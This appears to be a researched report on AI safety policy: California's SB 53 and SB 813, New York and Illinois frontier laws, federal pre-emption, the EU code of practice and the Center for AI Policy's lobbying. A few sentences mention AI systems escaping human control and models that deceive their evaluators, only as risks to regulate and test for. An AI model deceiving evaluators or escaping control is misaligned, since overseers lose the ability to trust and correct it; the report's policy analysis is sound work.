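The report recommended that developers publish information about their training data, safety practices, security and testing. It also recommended protections for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It described training compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold, but advised combining it with other measures and keeping it up to date. It took no position on any particular bill.

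Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, citing the report as his reason. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law-firm note, describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the report.

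The recommendations fared unevenly:

- The law requires developers to publish their safety and testing practices, but not what the report wanted to know about training data.
- It sets up incident reporting.
- It protects whistleblowers, but the bill did so before the draft report appeared.
- It tells a state department to review the definitions every year, which fits the advice to keep thresholds up to date.
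- It does not require independent assessment. Developers only have to state how far they involved outside evaluators.

Legislators removed an independent assessment requirement from SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general.

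Most of what survived was also in the 2023 paper and in SB 1047, so it did not originate with the report. The report seems to have contributed mainly by selecting from existing ideas and giving them the authority of people the governor had chosen. That authority mattered because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

It is less clear whether the report's evidence persuaded Newsom. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, if anything, focuses more narrowly on the biggest developers, because it reserves its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a model. Anthropic also endorsed it, and the rest of the industry opposed it less strongly. The report may have changed Newsom's mind,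 or it may have given him a respectable way to sign a bill he would have accepted a year earlier, which would be closer to what Weiss called political use.

The commissioned report clearly did better than research that researchers choose for themselves, both in speed and in its traceable influence on the law. The group had a deadline, a specific question and a reader with the power to act. But some of its members had already worked on frontier AI policy. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recalls that she, Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly had proposed a national registry of frontier models in July 2023. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who led much of the writing of the California report, was among those who commented on *Frontier AI Regulation*. This earlier work, which no official had requested, prepared people to answer quickly when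 an official did ask, much as Dafoe's field-building model predicts. The model fits Li and Chayes less well, because they had made their names in computer science.

Advocates also carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53. The California Legislature (2025) lists the sponsors of SB 53 as Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and a new group, the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on SB 53 for Encode. By the time the governor was ready to sign a bill, Wiener and these groups had already spent two years drafting.

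### What the state laws kept

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way, but after the legislature had voted. The bill that Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got passed in June 2025, like SB 1047, banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions like California's, which they did in March 2026. The table shows the amended version.

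| | 2023 paper | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Models that could have severely dangerous capabilities | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Large developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Risk assessments that meet agreed standards | Written protocol and a means of shutdown | Public plan that the developer writes and must follow | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
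| Dangerous models | No release; possibly a licence | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Information for the state | Disclosure, perhaps compulsory | Yearly statement of compliance | Summaries of risks from internal use | Registration of developers | Access to audit reports |
| Incident reports | For serious accidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Modelled on SB 53 |
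| Outside checks | Audits and expert testing | Yearly audit | Disclosure of any outside testing | Similar to SB 53 | Yearly audit |
| Status | Proposal | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Signed July 2026 |

The laws in all three states kept safety plans, incident reports and a focus on the largest developers. Licensing proposals never made it into a bill, and the ban on releasing dangerous models was in the first bills but not the final laws. Penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computation could have been fined up to $10 million for a first serious violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's fullest requirements.

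SB 53 also requires less of safety plans than the 2023 proposal did, though this loss is less visible. The proposal would have required a company to meet standards that other people had helped write. Under SB 53, a company writes its own plan, explains how it takes national and international standards into account, and must then do what it promised. A company that promises little can comply fairly easily. Journalists, investors and rivals may notice a weak plan because it is published, but no official can reject it for being too weak.

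New York has adopted a more limited form of registration than Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed. Their registry would have covered individual models, and developers would have told the government in confidence about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Businesses buying a model would have had to check that it was registered, so a government could have halted its use by suspending the registration. Hadfield wrote in February 2026 that the United States still had no registration system specific to AI. New York amended its law a month later, but it registers companies rather than models and does not require their customers to check anything.

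Illinois has restored the audit requirement. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can see the reports, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

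California legislators had tried to require audits in several bills besides SB 53, including bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter the committee quotes, business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common standards or professional discipline. This argument suits companies that would rather not be audited, but the committee took it seriously, and Anderljung and colleagues had also wanted governments to develop standards and testers early. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist yet for frontier AI.

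In June 2026, as the committee notes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, with power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. He compared this to the regulation of aircraft, as the 2023 paper had.

### Federal attempts at pre-emption

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws. Technology companies have asked it to do so because they would rather follow one set of rules. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute.

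Federal attempts to block state AI laws began before SB 53 became law. The House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It accepted that states could keep enforcing general laws to protect children and consumers but, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), said they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", a restriction that would cover all three frontier laws.

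These moves do not cancel state laws by themselves, but pressure can weaken those laws without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The more serious threat to the frontier laws came from a bipartisan bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to meet national requirements. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered developers with more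 than $500 million in revenue and made them publish a "frontier AI framework". It counted a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be badly hurt, or if the damage could exceed $1 billion. SB 53 contains all of these provisions, and the federal drafters fairly clearly drew on it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of the state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Later that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill into a minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter laws. Illinois' audits might survive under such a rule, depending on how "stricter"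 is defined.

The present bill expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. State legislators remain wary of any freeze. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, told a Washington conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Regulatory markets, from a 2019 paper to SB 813

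California's newest AI safety law has a longer history than SB 53. In December 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, released *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which built on a model from Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. They thought that governments lacked the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry's own standards would leave important public choices to private companies.

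Their solution was to divide the work between governments and private regulators. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, which develop their own methods of achieving that outcome and compete for customers. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of a private regulator for banks that builds software to sample and check the banks' transactions automatically.

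A company might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Clark and Hadfield proposed that private regulators compete on cost and convenience but never on how well they achieve the public goal. The government would audit whether they achieve that goal and could take away their licences.

In March 2025 State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. The sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes money from philanthropists and none from corporations. Under the bill, the attorney general would approve private organisations to write safety standards and certify AI models against them. Certification would be voluntary. As an incentive, an injured person could not sue over a certified model unless somebody had caused the harm intentionally.

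Unlike Clark and Hadfield's original design, this version did not require companies to buy regulation or the state to set measurable outcomes. The attorney general only had to judge whether an organisation's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" and could not modify the plan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. They gave the example of a company that knowingly puts certified self-driving cars with serious faults on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family would be unable to sue. The staff also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and expected only a handful of organisations to qualify.

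McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut, but the bill still stalled in 2025. By summer 2026 it included a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, but legislators removed the commission before the final vote. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records a vote of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and no votes against in the Senate, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

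Little of the original design is left. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for revoking that status. Companies don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do can pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence and transparency. Together the two laws address some of the business groups' complaints about who may audit AI, but they don't require an audit.

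There is good evidence that the bill's idea came from the paper. Hadfield praised SB 813 in the press release that launched it and signed an open letter in its favour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast on which she appeared with Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman, presents private regulatory markets as the pair's proposal, "introduced as California's SB 813". Fathom's account of its approach, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, likewise has the government set goals and authorise a market of expert bodies.

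The bill's backers, however, described its origins differently. In *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, Freedman said that "tried-and-true public-private governance models" had inspired it. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* compares the bill to the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. When Newsom signed it, McNerney's office credited the governor's expert panel with recommending independent evaluation. The Assembly committee's long analysis of July 2026 does not mention Clark and Hadfield.

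The panel is an unlikely source for the original design, because its draft report appeared only eight days before McNerney introduced the bill. It probably helped later by giving the governor a reason to sign. The most likely account is that Hadfield took the idea to Fathom, or developed it further with Freedman, and that Fathom took it to McNerney. A researcher who kept working on her proposal for years and an organisation willing to lobby for it got it into a bill, but they could not stop the legislature from changing its main features. The bill was signed almost seven years after the first paper.

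Like SB 813, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan uses the term "independent verification organizations", but a federal office would license them and large developers would have to hire one every six months. In that respect, the draft is closer to the 2019 paper than SB 813 is. However, the organizations would assess each company against its own safety plan, whereas Clark and Hadfield wanted the government to set the outcomes.

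## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act already required developers to evaluate their most capable models and to reduce the "systemic risks" those models pose. The thirteen experts who drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI had to work out what this meant in practice, including on several points where nobody knew the answer. They had about as much time as Governor Newsom's advisers but a harder task, because the advisers could mostly choose among measures that other people had already proposed.

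### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict requirements for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters, but a general-purpose model can power both. National governments proposed extending the requirements for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems and letting the Commission settle the details later. The European Parliament wanted to put duties directly on the developers of foundation models.

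In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The December deal kept binding duties but left much of their content to a code of practice.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluating them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

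CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that EU product-safety laws usually state goals and leave the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. According to the European AI Office (2024), a company that follows such a standard should be presumed to comply with the law. But standards often take years, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI were due to apply in August 2025. The code was meant to fill the gap until the standards were ready. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code appeared.

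This arrangement also let negotiators agree on a duty to evaluate models without agreeing on what a good evaluation was.

### The drafting calendar

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules for general-purpose models, organised the drafting.

- 30 July 2024: the AI Office opens a consultation and invites people to take part.
- 18 September: the consultation closes with about 430 responses.
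- 30 September: nearly 1,000 people attend the online opening meeting, and the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs begin work in four groups.
- 14 November: the chairs publish a first draft. Mondaq (2024) counts about 35 open questions in it.
- 19 December: they publish a second draft, after 354 written submissions on the first.
- 11 March 2025: they publish a third draft.
- 2 May: the legal deadline passes without a code.
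- 10 July: the Commission publishes the final code.
- 2 August 2025: the duties begin to apply to new models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's power to enforce them with fines begins.

The participants included model developers, companies that build products on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. National governments followed the work through a board of their representatives, and public bodies from outside the EU observed. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

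The code came out ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties began. IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, had called the timetable very ambitious. The chairs had produced the European AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in about six weeks, and admitted in it that there had been "insufficient time" to write detailed proposals.

The delay mattered less than it might have, because the Commission could not impose fines for another year. It promised that during that year it would treat signatories who had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code is voluntary, but signing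 it gives developers a simpler way to show compliance than the other means they would have to use.

### What makes a risk systemic

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant effect on the EU market or on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Many dangers could fit this definition. In its consultation form, reproduced in Homo Digitalis' *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the AI Office listed seven main risks, including discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and asked whether the list was complete.

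In November the chairs published a different list, with six risks. It added the use of AI to automate AI research and no longer listed major accidents separately. The chairs were still asking which criteria should decide whether a risk was systemic.

The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* had listed four very similar dangerous capabilities two years earlier, and its lead author, Markus Anderljung, was one of the code's vice-chairs. By 2025, however, companies and governments were using similar lists, so the resemblance doesn't show where the code's list came from.

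Researchers had no agreed test for adding items to the list or removing them, and more research might not have produced one. An experiment can measure how often a model treats women and men differently, but it cannot settle whether the result belongs in the same legal category as help with a nerve agent.

The final text avoids this problem with a procedure. Signatories compile a list of further risks that might be systemic, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of that part of the code. Large-scale discrimination was on the November list, but companies now have to assess it as a systemic risk only if they identify it as one through this procedure.

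### How much risk is acceptable

The consultation also asked whether developers should determine "acceptable levels of risks", with figures for probability and severity. The first draft told developers to sort risks into tiers, including one for risks that would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs then asked readers what the tiers should be, and whether a standard or consensus was forming.

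*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Anderljung had co-written in June 2024, offered some research to use here. It compares two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, for example a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a given number of people. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, because AI lacks a long accident record like aviation's. The paper therefore advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. It also says that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

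The code follows the first piece of advice but not the second. Signatories define their own tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company might set one tier at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and a higher tier at helping an expert design a new one. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough. The code also calls for an "appropriate" safety margin.

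If a company finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced them. If it finds them acceptable, it must give the AI Office a detailed justification and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is stricter than SB 53, which does not require a company to withhold a model. But the code contains no figure that an official could cite if they thought a company had set its limit too high.

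Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, asked in its reply who would decide that a risk was unacceptable, and wanted independent assessors to take part in the process. Under the final text, the company decides, although it often has to let outsiders test the model.

Missing research explains only part of this. How much danger the public should accept is a political question, and the EU's elected institutions had not answered it. Better risk estimates would have made a numerical limit easier to defend, but someone would still have had to choose the limit.

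### When an evaluation is good enough

The gap in knowledge about evaluations was more clearly scientific. The first draft required "best-in-class" evaluations but included open questions about how to tell whether a method suited a given model and risk, and whether an evaluation had been thorough enough.

Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist who became another of the vice-chairs, had already described the difficulty. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared official documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical tools then available. Article 55 was one of their examples. They found no clear account of how to evaluate a model's capabilities both comprehensively and reliably. They also cited a review by other researchers that had found no evaluations for a wide range of risks. It was often uncertain whether existing tests measured what they were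 supposed to.

They found similar gaps in other rules. The AI Act and Biden's executive order both required developers to report large training runs, but governments had no way to check whether someone was training a large model without telling them. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but researchers have no generally accepted definition of fairness. American and Chinese rules required protection for personal data, but attackers could still extract it from language models.

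*Position* relies on selected passages from five documents, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are. Its case on evaluations is convincing, and the final code supports it. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and appropriate to the model and the risk, and must include some open-ended testing to catch behaviour nobody thought to look for. The code lists possible methods, such as question sets, attacks by testers who try to make the model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. An appendix adds requirements on how to carry out evaluations. These provisions do not establish how much testing is enough, and where the science does not allow a complete assessment, the code invokes the precautionary principle.

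The term "state-of-the-art" partly avoids the question, but it also lets research change what companies have to do without any amendment to the law. If somebody publishes a clearly better test for models that deceive their evaluators, signatories will find it hard to justify using the old one. Few research agendas have had such a direct route to instrumental use. This route works only if the AI Office has people who can tell when a company's methods have fallen behind.

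Reuel and Soder's group also doubted that governments had enough of these people. They cited a 2017 American survey in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and more than 65% joined private companies. That survey is weak evidence about Brussels in 2025, but the people who drafted the code's safety chapter provided better evidence in a statement published alongside it. They praised the AI Office's staff but said there were far too few of them, and they wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people. They also wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier, because the staff were always working to urgent deadlines. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark had asked governments to build that kind of capacity.

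### The researchers who led the drafting

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprints their biographies, and several had worked on AI governance:

- Markus Anderljung, of GovAI, had spent time on secondment to the British Cabinet Office.
- Marta Ziosi studied standards for frontier AI at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
- Anka Reuel was writing a doctorate at Stanford on technical AI governance.
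- Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising a minister.
- Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center in Berlin and was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety.
- Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford, worked on the code's transparency rules and also on the California report.

The others included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known computer scientists in the field; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and two professors of copyright law.

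Dafoe's field-building model predicts something like this. When officials needed help, they turned in part to people who had already been studying the problem, including a researcher from the institute Dafoe had founded. The copyright experts did not need AI governance programmes, because law faculties had been training people like them for decades. But few institutions outside AI governance were producing people who knew about risk thresholds for frontier models, so early funding for the subject probably enlarged the pool of qualified applicants.

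Still, only Anderljung has a clear connection to the early Oxford group. Bengio became known for his work in machine learning, and Rajkumar came from start-ups and a ministry. The researchers also left after advising the Commission on the code for nine months, and by their own account the permanent staff still lacked the capacity to keep up.

The drafters' technical training did not supply the missing answers either. *Position* ended with the promise of a research agenda, which appeared a month later, in July 2024, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024). It started from what policymakers were trying to do, as critics of earlier agendas had wanted, and set out technical questions that researchers would have to answer for governance to work. Anderljung, Rajkumar and Bengio were among its co-authors. By October all three, along with Reuel, were writing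 rules that depended on some of these open problems, and they had no time to solve them first.

The research came late, but it is hard to say that researchers had ignored officials. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a duty to evaluate models, more than seven months before the AI Office asked the public what such an evaluation should involve. That was too little time for anyone to develop a reliable method.

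### Objections from civil society and industry

Homo Digitalis objected that the consultation's list of main risks singled out discrimination and privacy instead of covering the full range of fundamental rights. It also wanted the code to refer to infringements of rights instead of harm. European courts can find that someone's rights have been violated without proof of harm, and people outside a company rarely have the documents to prove that its model harmed them. The final code keeps fundamental rights among the kinds of risk that companies must consider, but none of the four risks they must all assess is mainly about those rights.

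The format of the consultation made detailed input harder. Most written answers were limited to 700 characters, or about a hundred words, although respondents could attach a document. Participants then had two weeks to comment on the first draft. Model developers could comment too, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. This was reasonable, since they would have to apply the code and knew the most about how models are tested. But it gave them an advantage, which was probably greatest where there was the least independent research.

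Before the work started, three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

Companies complained mainly about burden and uncertainty. IAPP reports that technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act and that it refused. When the code appeared, the Commission hadn't published its guidance on who counted as a provider of a general-purpose model. Companies therefore had about three weeks to read the code, find out whether it applied to them and decide whether to sign. The complaint was fair, even though the Commission was lenient in the first year.

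Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the code adds any obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The flexibility that worried Homo Digitalis may have made the code easier for these companies to accept, since much of it resembles what several of them already did under their own safety policies.

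### What researchers have studied less

The code mostly concerns what a model can do, and only partly what happens once people use it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that research has the same imbalance. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at five large AI companies or six American universities. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety work increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

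They then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words associated with risky uses and known problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. They credited an institution with half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there. On this count, about 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with any of these subjects. Companies had produced the equivalent of nine papers on medicine and nine on finance, while universities had produced 53 on medicine and 36 on finance.

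These figures depend heavily on the search terms. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so a study of diagnosis that used none of these words would not count. The 4% and 6% are also shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety, so they don't show what share of safety papers is about deployment.

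The count is good evidence that a few influential institutions published little under these headings, but much weaker evidence about AI governance agendas. Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance research" to mean technical and applied work on safety and reliability, which includes a great deal of engineering that no policy researcher planned. Their sample includes work from think tanks such as GovAI, CSET and the Ada Lovelace Institute only if someone at one of the eleven institutions was a co-author. It also leaves out most of what reaches officials directly, including memos, briefings and replies to consultations. Counting papers also can't show whether anyone in government asked for or read them.

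Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives and partly on a preoccupation with catastrophic risk. They say a simpler obstacle is that outsiders rarely see companies' records of how people use their products. They propose giving vetted researchers and auditors access to these records, with legal protection for both sides. The recommendation is unsurprising, since co-author Tim O'Reilly helped propose the national registry of frontier models in 2023 and the group's project campaigns for disclosure. But the obstacle is real, and adding questions about hospitals and banks to a research agenda would not remove it.

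The code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to a model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, the code does not entitle evaluators to records of what users did with the model.

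## The Center for AI Policy and the backlog of undrafted proposals

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, had a complete draft bill for just over a year, but Congress had no plans to pass anything like it. In Brussels, by contrast, officials had a law and a deadline before anyone had written the code of practice. In May 2025, as CAIP's money was running out, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, began publishing a series of essays arguing that the movement to reduce the dangers of advanced AI had hired far too many researchers and far too few advocates, and that good proposals were going to waste as a result.

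### A draft bill and 406 meetings

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, lists Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, as legislative director. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. CAIP set itself up as a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit whose donors get no tax deduction but which can lobby freely, so it could openly ask Congress for particular laws.

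In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. A year later it revised the bill to suit Republicans better, giving more of the work to private auditors and less to officials. As Green-Lowe describes it, the bill would do the following:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire private auditors. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found one inadequate.
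- The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and identify their customers. Wholesalers would report sales if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- If several companies contributed to a catastrophe, victims could recover the full damages from any of them. Private groups could sue once tangible losses reached $1 billion, and the federal government could sue on the public's behalf.
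- The government could step in at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

Drafting the bill raised questions that researchers can skip in a paper. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. CAIP's staff learned from people at NIST, the measurement agency, that it was not a regulator and did not want to enforce anything. They concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and Senator Romney and his colleagues chose the same arrangement in a narrower bill that December. Green-Lowe doubts that anyone would have learned this from a literature review.

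By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, although it had never employed more than ten people and had only two lobbyists at the end. Green-Lowe reports that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but he does not name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion. None of the three bills passed. Several offices also invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and CAIP submitted fifteen.

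The meetings convinced him that officials lacked basic facts more than they lacked research. In December 2024 at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of Congress who didn't know that there is no simple way to see how a language model reaches its answers.

CAIP had a usable bill, people to promote it and, towards the end, some requests from officials, yet Congress enacted no part of the bill. This is only weak evidence that the field lacks more than drafting and advocacy, because CAIP had less than two years and the Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed unusually few laws. Green-Lowe never expected quick success either. He wanted congressional staff to know the bill well enough to use it after a disaster or a change in public opinion. He thought the spring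 of 2023 might have been such a moment, and that his movement had wasted it because it lacked a concrete policy and a network to promote one. CAIP opened a little too late for that moment and took another ten months to publish its bill.

### How CAIP lost its funding

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) needed about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left when Green-Lowe published his first essay. He listed eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. CAIP says it ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a grassroots network. It would need roughly $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart.

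Green-Lowe had a direct interest in his conclusion that funders should move money from research to advocacy, because he was running an advocacy group with a month of cash left. He was open about this, and his series page, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, describes the first essay as partly a fundraiser. His interest is a good reason to check his calculations, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

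### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Advocates were still citing the ratio in 2026.

He spent a few hours gathering the numbers from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He sorted people mostly by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people working on technical safety, groups that mainly recruit or raise funds, and anyone who seemed to want no coordination of AI companies.

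He did not publish the list because some organisations prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, and he feared that a quarrel about naming them would distract from his point. He offered to show it to people with a legitimate reason to see it. Others can repeat the exercise but cannot check his judgements. The decimal places also suggest more precision than snap judgements about job titles can give.

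Some of the groups he excluded could easily be added back. He left out CAIP's staff of 10 because they would soon be looking for other work, and Epoch AI's 22 because they mostly forecast trends in AI. He also left out three groups because they are based in Britain, although Americans use their work too: GovAI with 32 research posts, Apollo Research with 20 and the Center on Long-Term Risk with 12.

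| Count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's figures | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding CAIP's 10 as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding the British groups' 64 as researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Making all three changes | 288.5 | 65.75 | 4.4 |

None of these changes brings the ratio below 3. The British figure is probably too high, because Apollo Research mostly tests models for deceptive behaviour, which is closer to the technical work he left out elsewhere. CAIP's ten also included policy staff whom he might have counted as researchers at another organisation.

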